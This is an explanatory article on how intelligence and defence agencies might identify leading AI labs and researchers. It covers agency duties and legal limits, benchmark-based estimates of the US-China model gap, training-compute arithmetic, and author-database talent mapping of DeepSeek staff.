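# Can intelligence and defence agencies identify the leading AI researchers and labs?

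## What would an agency need to know, and whose job is it?

A small number of organisations, called frontier labs, develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. The best known are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their main rivals, including DeepSeek, are Chinese. Governments now treat these models as a matter of national security, because armies and intelligence services use them and because a model that writes good software can also help someone break into it. Intelligence and defence agencies therefore want to know which labs and people are leading the field, at home and abroad.

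A lab trains a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until the model predicts its training data well. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders like this measure because they can estimate it from physical facts. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the chips spend 40% of that capacity on useful work. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Without seeing the model, someone who knows how many chips the lab bought and how long it ran them can estimate how large a training run it could carry out, but not how well it used the chips.

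### Four tasks

Identifying the leading labs and researchers is really four tasks, and they get harder in this order:

1. Naming the leading labs.
2. Ranking the labs and measuring the gaps between them.
3. Naming the people whose work matters most.
4. Judging capabilities that nobody has published.

Anyone who follows the news can name most of the labs, since labs want customers and announce their models. Ranking them requires tests and some agreement about what to test. Identifying the leading researchers is harder still, because hundreds of people may work on one model and outsiders seldom see who had the idea that made it work. Perhaps only a lab's own staff have direct evidence of its unpublished capabilities.

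A state has several uses for the answers. Warning depends on knowing how far ahead or behind its companies are, because a government that believes they lead by two years will plan differently from one that believes they lead by three months. Export controls require names and addresses, because officials often apply them to particular firms. Recruitment requires identifying individuals, either to hire them or to persuade foreign scientists to talk. In a crisis, such as the theft of a model, officials need to know whom to call immediately.

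To counter espionage, the FBI needs to know which American labs and teams hold the most valuable secrets. In autumn 2026 it arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not call it state-sponsored.

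Mistakes matter more in some of these uses than in others. An analyst who writes warnings can work with a list of labs that is somewhat too long. But an official who blacklists a company, or a prosecutor who charges a scientist, does real harm if the name is wrong.

### Where the information comes from

Agencies sort intelligence by how they obtain it. *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's official introduction, lists six kinds, four of which matter most for AI. Human intelligence comes from people, such as an engineer who agrees to talk or a supplier who mentions a large order. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, often taken by satellite, which can show a data centre under construction and the power lines that feed it.

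Open-source intelligence comes from material anyone can read or buy, and is unrelated to open-source software. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, counted academic papers, financial statements, industry reports and commercial satellite images as open sources in its 2021 chapter summary, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*.

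Analysts combine all of these in technical intelligence, the study of other countries' science and technology. Open sources help a lot with identifying labs and somewhat less with ranking them. Secret methods are worth using mainly to learn about capabilities that a lab has not disclosed, and someone still has to understand what they collect. For example, a test score in an intercepted email is of little use to a reader who does not know the test.

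### Who has which duty

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies and offices. Their basic charter is *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008. The table lists the duties relevant to AI and each body's approximate British counterpart. The Commerce Department is not one of the 18, but the table includes it because it controls exports.

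| US body | Duty that bears on AI | Nearest British counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Sets priorities for collection, assigns analysis, advises the president | Joint Intelligence Organisation, in the Cabinet Office |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Collects and analyses foreign intelligence; leads on human sources abroad | Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) |
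| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects signals intelligence; helps secure the government's most sensitive computer systems | GCHQ |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Supplies defence intelligence to the defence secretary and commanders | Defence Intelligence |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates spies inside the country and coordinates secret collection there | MI5, which has no power of arrest |
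| Department of Commerce | Controls exports of advanced chips and other technology | Department for Business and Trade |

These duties are divided by collection method and customer, so the NSA handles signals and the DIA serves the military. None of them corresponds to a field of science, so a question about AI falls to several agencies at once. To coordinate the work, the White House order allows the director to set up a national intelligence centre for a priority subject, or to appoint a "mission manager" as the principal adviser on one. The 2021 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for a similar role, an executive in charge of collection on emerging technology. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, also has a duty to lend scientific expertise to the other agencies.

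### Foreign and domestic

Most frontier AI work is in the United States, where the agencies with the strongest means of collection are most restricted in using them. Executive Order 12333 protects "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, people the agency knows are permanent residents, associations made up mostly of citizens and permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all meet that definition.

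Whether someone is a US person depends on their legal status. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works at a lab in San Francisco is a US person, but a colleague on a temporary visa is not, even though the lab that employs them both is. An American who takes a job at a lab in Beijing is still a US person.

Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order's main limits on the means are these:

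- The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the country, except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance.
- Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.
- Nobody may join an American organisation on an agency's behalf without telling that organisation, unless approved procedures allow it and the agency's head judges it essential to a lawful purpose.

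The FBI has more latitude, but before it uses any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Being the best AI lab in the world does not meet that standard. Statutes add further rules, most importantly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court.

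Agencies may still read whatever a lab publishes and accept whatever it shares voluntarily. They may also investigate a foreign spy on its staff and keep foreign intelligence that concerns an American company. So the law hardly limits their ability to identify the leading American labs, though it does restrict their access to unpublished work.

That makes it harder to rank foreign labs, which is plainly the agencies' job. To judge how far a Chinese lab trails the frontier, an analyst has to know how capable the best models are, and the best may be one that an American company has not released. The analyst then depends on the company's willingness to share information, or on bodies that deal with the labs themselves, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The NSA has its own, narrower way to learn about the labs' models, because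 its director designates those with notable cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

Britain draws the line more by place. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, MI6 gathers information about people outside the British Islands. Nearly all the leading labs are therefore foreign to a British agency, but the strongest are in the United States, Britain's closest ally.

In Washington, the division has recently blurred at the top. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that President Trump also gave Clayton the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, so the head of foreign intelligence now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton chairs a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and has 120 days to report to the president on risks and opportunities, according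 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ترمب يعلن تشكيل فريق لتقييم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The new post gives the director a reason to talk to the labs regularly, but coordinating policy is different from collecting intelligence, and the post does not by itself loosen the rules on US persons.

### A technology the state did not pay for

The legal line would matter less if the government had paid for the work. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It chose the sites and cleared the scientists, so it already knew which American laboratories led in bomb design. The Pentagon has less control over defence contractors, but it still writes the specification for a fighter aircraft and checks progress against it.

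AI labs fit neither pattern. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this comparison in a 2024 commentary for the center, writing that several private companies develop the most advanced AI, largely govern themselves, and sell mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, co-written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest buyers of a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate.

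An agency that buys a finished model learns little about the next one, and agencies have not always had even the current one. In June 2026 Trump ordered them to speed up procurement to close the gap between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff. An analyst who cannot use the best public models at work will find it hard to judge a foreign lab's claim to have matched them.

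### The current orders

That instruction is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. In Section 4(e), the part that bears most directly on foreign labs, the president tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technology, its uses, and the policies around it that threaten American security or competitiveness. The technology includes chips, data centres, training data, models and finished applications. The Secretary of State is to plan how to share the findings with allies.

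The memorandum's section makes clear whose job this is but gives less detail about what the job involves. Most of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none. The list of subjects includes chips and governance but not researchers, and the public text names no company or country. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may be more specific. The president addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, but none from Commerce, which needs the names of foreign firms for its export controls. A year earlier, the White House had given Commerce a role through CAISI. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of helping to assess foreign frontier projects, along with the Energy Department and the National Security Council.

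Two other sections concern work within the United States, and both depend on someone in government knowing which companies and experts to approach. Under section 4(c), defence, energy and intelligence chiefs are to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The help includes vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and defending against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Under section 5(b), the government's personnel office is to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on.

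The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, outlines what the agencies already believed about foreign AI. AI gets about a page out of 34, more prominence than in the two previous years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" and says it aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. It lists China's strengths as a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing set of foreign partnerships.

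That is a ranking of countries. The public assessment names no AI lab or researcher, and it gives no figure for the gap between China and the United States, whether in months, compute or test results. It does name the Sinaloa Cartel and the satellite service Starlink, put al-Qaeda's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000, and project more than 16,000 missiles able to threaten the United States by 2035. The analysts also offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, so a reader cannot tell whether the analysts lacked the names of the Chinese labs or chose not to publish them.

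Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, kept to the same level of detail when she presented the assessment to the Senate (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She said the attackers in an August 2025 extortion campaign had used "an AI tool", but named neither the tool nor the company that made it.

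## How can an outsider tell which labs lead?

The most direct way to compare AI labs is to test their released models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers, such as solving competition mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and testers pay to send tasks to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone can download and run it. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign agency can examine them on its own computers without asking the developer.

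### Testing released models

A score depends partly on how the tester runs the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a model from the Beijing lab Z.ai, using instructions that Z.ai had supplied for the mathematics problems. Without those instructions, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 and three of the strongest American models all scored between 95% and 100% on those problems, so rewording the instructions could have changed their ranking.

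Tests this easy no longer separate strong models. CAISI found much bigger differences on PortBench, a secret test it wrote in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Keeping test questions secret helps because published ones tend to end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without the skill. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to.

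Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, its V4 Pro model looked about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI (2026) used different benchmarks, including private ones, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the American government and hardly neutral, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

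### Combining many tests into one number

New models appear every few weeks, and two rival models often have scores on different tests. Suppose one model has scores on an easy test and a medium one, while another has scores on the medium test and a hard one. The medium test allows a direct comparison, and the models' scores also help to place the other two tests on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. They predict each result with one formula:

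score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a full unit above it scores 88%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so scores on very easy and very hard tests reveal little about capability.

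The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three or fewer results. A program set every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty to zero, then adjusted them until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. This took a few seconds. Because the formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, the team fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark at zero as a reference point.

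Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In its comparison of American and Chinese models, with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152. The best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek scored about 145. The likely range was 151 to 159 for Gemini and 149 to 157 for GPT-5.2, so it was unclear from the index which American company led. DeepSeek's range ended at 147, below both of those ranges.

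A single number also doesn't show which tasks a lab's models are best at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An official worried about hacking would want a different ranking from an official worried about the analysis of drone footage.

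The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used its Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, about 8% lower. On the company's Intelligence Index, the same two models scored 65 and 47, a 28% difference, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

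Readers can learn very little from percentages like these alone. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Yet on CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

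### The gap in months

Most analysts therefore express the gap as the time since the leaders were as good as the followers are now. Some compare only hacking skill, which matters most for security. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. DeepSeek has also published an estimate for V4 Pro, reported in AI Central's *A week of new models*. The table lists these alongside the broader estimates.

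| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, capability index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, reported by AI Central | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, capability index | 4 months on average |
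| Tveit Ihle, reported by Hindustan Times | June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

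The choice of tests explains much of the spread, but how analysts count the months also matters. The leaders improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of their models. An analyst can measure the gap from the newer, stronger model, which makes it look small, or from the older, weaker one, which makes it look large. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's results and compare the lines.

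Raschka dates each open model by the first closed model that matched or beat it, which tends to give a small lag. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed.

The methods can give quite different lags even when applied to Epoch AI's own figures. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier by 8 index points in 2026, which it equated with four months. But it also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Perhaps the frontier has moved faster this year, or the timing of its jumps happened to shorten the measured lag.

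Several of these comparisons are between open and closed models, which correspond only roughly to Chinese and American models. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, well behind Kimi. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. It lets a lab reach a given score sooner than it could alone, so a lab that trails by four months could not necessarily take the lead in five. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that better defences against it, together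 with tighter rules on renting chips, could widen the gap to nine months.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when labs achieved their results. As Raschka notes, a lab may have reached a given score months before it published the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind only by ignoring Mythos-class models and distillation, and by counting from public release.

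The higher estimates deserve more weight, because leaked test questions and unreleased American models both make the gap look smaller than it is. A Chinese lab could also be holding back a strong model, but only a very strong one would cancel both effects. For late 2026, the evidence fits a gap of roughly six to nine months on broad tests, with three months as a lower limit.

### Estimating training compute

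Tests measure models that already exist. To judge what a lab could build next, analysts look at its resources, starting with the compute that went into its last model. A common estimate is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per token for each active parameter. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

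DeepSeek gave the necessary numbers in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion of the model's parameters would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of 18. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for an updated version of the model.

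An outsider can also check the report against the speed of the chips. DeepSeek said that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or hours of work by one chip. That is about 10 billion seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chip was Nvidia's H800, which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common at the time, and twice as many in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips therefore ran at about 33% of their 16-bit limit, or 17% of their 8-bit limit, and both figures are believable. If DeepSeek had reported only 300,000 hours, the chips would have needed to run faster than they can.

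But this only checks that the numbers are consistent with each other, and nearly all of them come from DeepSeek. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published them, but outsiders have to take the number of tokens and the hours on trust.

DeepSeek priced the run at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a figure that many people later mistook for the cost of the whole enterprise. The calculation leaves out a good deal:

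- **Research.** DeepSeek excluded earlier research and trial experiments from the cost, and said so.
- **Failed runs.** It reported no serious setbacks in the final run. Earlier attempts that it abandoned would not appear in the total.
- **Other chips.** The run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. That sets a minimum for what DeepSeek had access to, and it may have had many more.

The formula is also becoming less useful because it covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and labs now put much more effort into the later stages that teach it to reason and carry out tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 7% in late 2026, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. An analyst who applied 6ND to those labs'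 newest models would miss most of the compute.

More compute does not reliably mean a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that GPT-5 used about an eighth of that, yet GPT-5 scored higher. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came within about two points of Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 estimates speculative, and it lists the compute for most of the leading closed models as "Unknown". Outsiders thus have better compute figures for the Chinese followers than for the American leaders.

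### Chips, buildings and electricity

Analysts who lack figures for a training run can count the equipment. They add up chip sales from manufacturers' accounts, customers' announcements and customs records, and look for the data centres on satellite images, which can show cooling units, backup generators and the substation that connects a site to the grid. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a site that can draw 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips. That is the number in the previous section's example of a 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP training run.

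This evidence is hard to fake on a large scale, and it can appear a year or more before the model does. It is less useful for working out who is using the chips and for what. A lab can use the same building to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and several labs may share the building.

Ownership can mislead even more. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies for some time, according to Tom's Hardware, so a count of chips inside China would miss some of what Chinese labs use. AI Central reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from two Chinese makers, Huawei and Cambricon, so counting only Nvidia's chips would miss more. Estimates would be even less reliable if the owner tried to conceal the site.

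National totals are an even worse guide to which labs lead. Qian points out that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding back China's labs, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity. Yet people often cite China's total generation, about twice that of the United States, as a reason to expect it to win in AI.

### Papers, revenue and staff

A technical paper can show skill that test scores don't measure. The DeepSeek-V3 report explained how the team trained a very large model with 8-bit arithmetic, which saves memory and time but easily introduces errors. It also explained how the team kept thousands of chips computing while they exchanged data. An expert reader could tell in December 2024 that the lab had excellent engineers. Papers are limited evidence, though, because labs choose whether to publish them. The more a company earns from a method, the less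 reason it has to publish it, so a lab that stops publishing may be falling behind or pulling ahead.

Revenue shows what customers will pay for and how many chips a lab can afford, but it can be a very poor measure of capability. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, hundreds of times as much, yet Z.ai's best model was only months behind. Companies that give their models away earn less from them, and Chinese labs also charge much lower prices.

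Counting staff has the same problem. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Job advertisements are more useful for learning a lab's plans, since a company that starts hiring chip designers or power engineers probably intends to design chips or build data centres.

### Who does this work

A few private organisations do much of the best-known public tracking. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index and publishes databases of models, data centres, chip sales and AI companies. It shows its methods, so a government analyst can check them or put in different numbers. It is not entirely independent of the labs, because Google DeepMind paid for the work on the index and two of the five people who wrote it up worked there.

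METR, a nonprofit, runs its own tests. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task must take people before the model fails at it half the time. A result in hours is easier for an official to interpret than an index score of 154. The two methods broadly agree. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explain 85% of the variation in METR's results (on a logarithmic scale). METR also tests some models before their release. It and UK AISI were among the outside evaluators that had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

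SemiAnalysis tracks chips, data centres and the labs' finances, and sells its detailed models to subscribers. Outsiders can check less of its work than of Epoch AI's. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing old and new AI models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what was hard when it was written.

It is difficult to tell how much governments use these three trackers. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 lists CAISI's own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources, but none of the trackers. CAISI does use a statistical method from the same family as Epoch AI's. The intelligence agencies do not say what they read, but they could easily use the public databases and could reproduce the index with a handful of competent people.

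### Which tasks public evidence can settle

Public evidence is enough to name the leading labs, as long as someone watches several labs and keeps the list up to date. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro took its place in April 2026, GLM-5.2 followed in June, and Moonshot regained the lead in July with Kimi K3.

It can also rank the labs in broad groups and show that the best public American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The exact order at the top is less certain and changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found in August 2026 that the longest lead since then was a little over three months. An annual assessment that named the leader would probably be out of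 date before the next one appeared.

Of these measures, only papers name the people responsible. An outsider who knows a lab's computing power and its last model can still estimate its unpublished capabilities only within a wide range.

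## How can an outsider tell which researchers matter most?

Papers are the easiest place to look for the people behind an AI model, because they list their authors. Talent mapping means using such records to work out who the important people in a field are, where they work and how they move. It requires no secret sources. A master's student collected most of the data for the best-known study of DeepSeek's researchers.

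### From papers to people

An analyst begins by choosing a set of papers, which decides who can appear on the map at all. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, uses papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that turns away about three-quarters of submissions. The 2022 conference accepted 2,671 papers, too many for the team to trace every author by hand. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the team drew a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors. When an analyst estimates a percentage from a random sample of n papers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most:

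1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

A sample of 186 papers has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to compare countries. But the sample leaves out 93% of the papers, so it can't serve as a list of the field's important people.

A program can extract authors' names from papers in seconds, but working out which records belong to the same person takes much longer. This is especially true for Chinese researchers, because names that differ in Chinese characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Databases of papers try to solve this by giving each author an ID. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked these IDs for 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe. In Clarivate's commercial database, 147 of the Chinese scholars had more than one ID, so searching by one ID would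 miss some of their work. Worse, 40 IDs mixed up the papers of different people. The same error affected five IDs among the American scholars and 171 among the Europeans, so it isn't limited to Chinese names.

In all three regions, OpenAlex, a free database, also had trouble separating people with the same name. In May 2026, a user reported in *Significant errors in author information* (Rodrigues Lucca, 2026) that different people still shared an ID.

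The analyst then traces each person's education and employers. MacroPolo's team used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and treated the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. They recorded the employer's home country separately from the country where the researcher works, so a researcher at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese company, counts as working in the United States for a Chinese employer. Someone looking for foreign access to American research would need to know both countries.

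Analysts usually decide who matters by counting citations or looking at who writes with whom. One common score is the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 13 has 13 papers each cited at least 13 times. MacroPolo avoided citations, partly because survey articles attract far more than their share and because groups of researchers can inflate each other's totals. To rank institutions, it divided one point per paper equally among the authors. That works reasonably well for a paper with two authors, who get half a point each. The DeepSeek-V3 report has 197 authors, so each would get about 0.005 points, whether they designed the model or labelled data for it.

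Finally, an agency has to keep its map of researchers up to date. The tracker's 2019 sample included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked them up again six years later and found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Many of those who stayed had moved from universities to companies, so an agency still using the 2019 data would have the right country for most of the researchers but the wrong employer for many.

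One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the strongest open-weight models. An agency trying to identify leading researchers would have learned more from Yang's name alone than from the figure of 87, which is the important number for a study of whether America retains its talent.

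### Countries are easier than people

These maps have been most useful for showing national trends. The share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Sheehan and Zhuang note that over the same period the share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese ones rose from 11% to 28%. By 2025 half the researchers presenting at the conference had begun their careers in China, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

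KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019.

But "top" covers many people here. At 4.7 authors a paper, the 2022 conference had about 12,500 author credits, though some people had more than one. MacroPolo also studied a narrower "most elite" group, the people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation, but even that group had 955 members. Many NeurIPS authors work on questions that have little to do with frontier models.

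Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) avoided sampling error by analysing every paper accepted in 2025, but they counted authors' institutions and did not trace careers.

### The people behind DeepSeek

A single lab's papers give a much shorter list. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the names on DeepSeek's first five papers. They counted 223 authors, found OpenAlex profiles for 211, and identified employers or universities for 201. Of those 201, 111 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point had an American affiliation, 31 of them for only one year. Thirty-one people were named on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston called this group the "Key Team".

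Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, added two papers and brought the total to 356 authors. The share with careers only in China barely changed, at 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%.

Some of the career histories in the 2025 study look wrong. Its list of American affiliations includes a cancer centre in Houston, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and Boston Children's Hospital, where OpenAlex listed one DeepSeek author as currently working. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he took both of his degrees at Zhejiang University in China and went on to run a Chinese hedge fund. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name.

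Zegart offered another explanation in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), saying that some of the authors had been in medical or bioengineering programmes. DeepSeek may well have hired a few such people, but that would not explain Liang's record.

A false American affiliation removes someone from the group with careers only in China, so the true share may be higher than 53.5%. The errors cast more doubt on the finding that authors with American ties were the most accomplished. If a database merges two people, the combined record has more citations and employers than either person had, which would produce this pattern even if American experience made no difference.

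Citations also take time to accumulate. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in the first study and 681 in the update, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's 2025 work. (The update reports that the Key Team's median rose from roughly 700 to 1,200, although the first study had put it at 501.) A ranking of Chinese researchers by citations in 2024 would have placed many of these people too low.

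DeepSeek's own labels were a better guide. In its paper on R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, the company marked 18 of 194 contributors as "core". Four of those 18 were also the only core contributors to its coding model in June 2024, and they appeared on all five papers. A reader could have compiled that short list in a few minutes in January 2025 without any citation data. This method relies on the company labelling people honestly, which it could stop doing at any time.

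### Who the papers leave out

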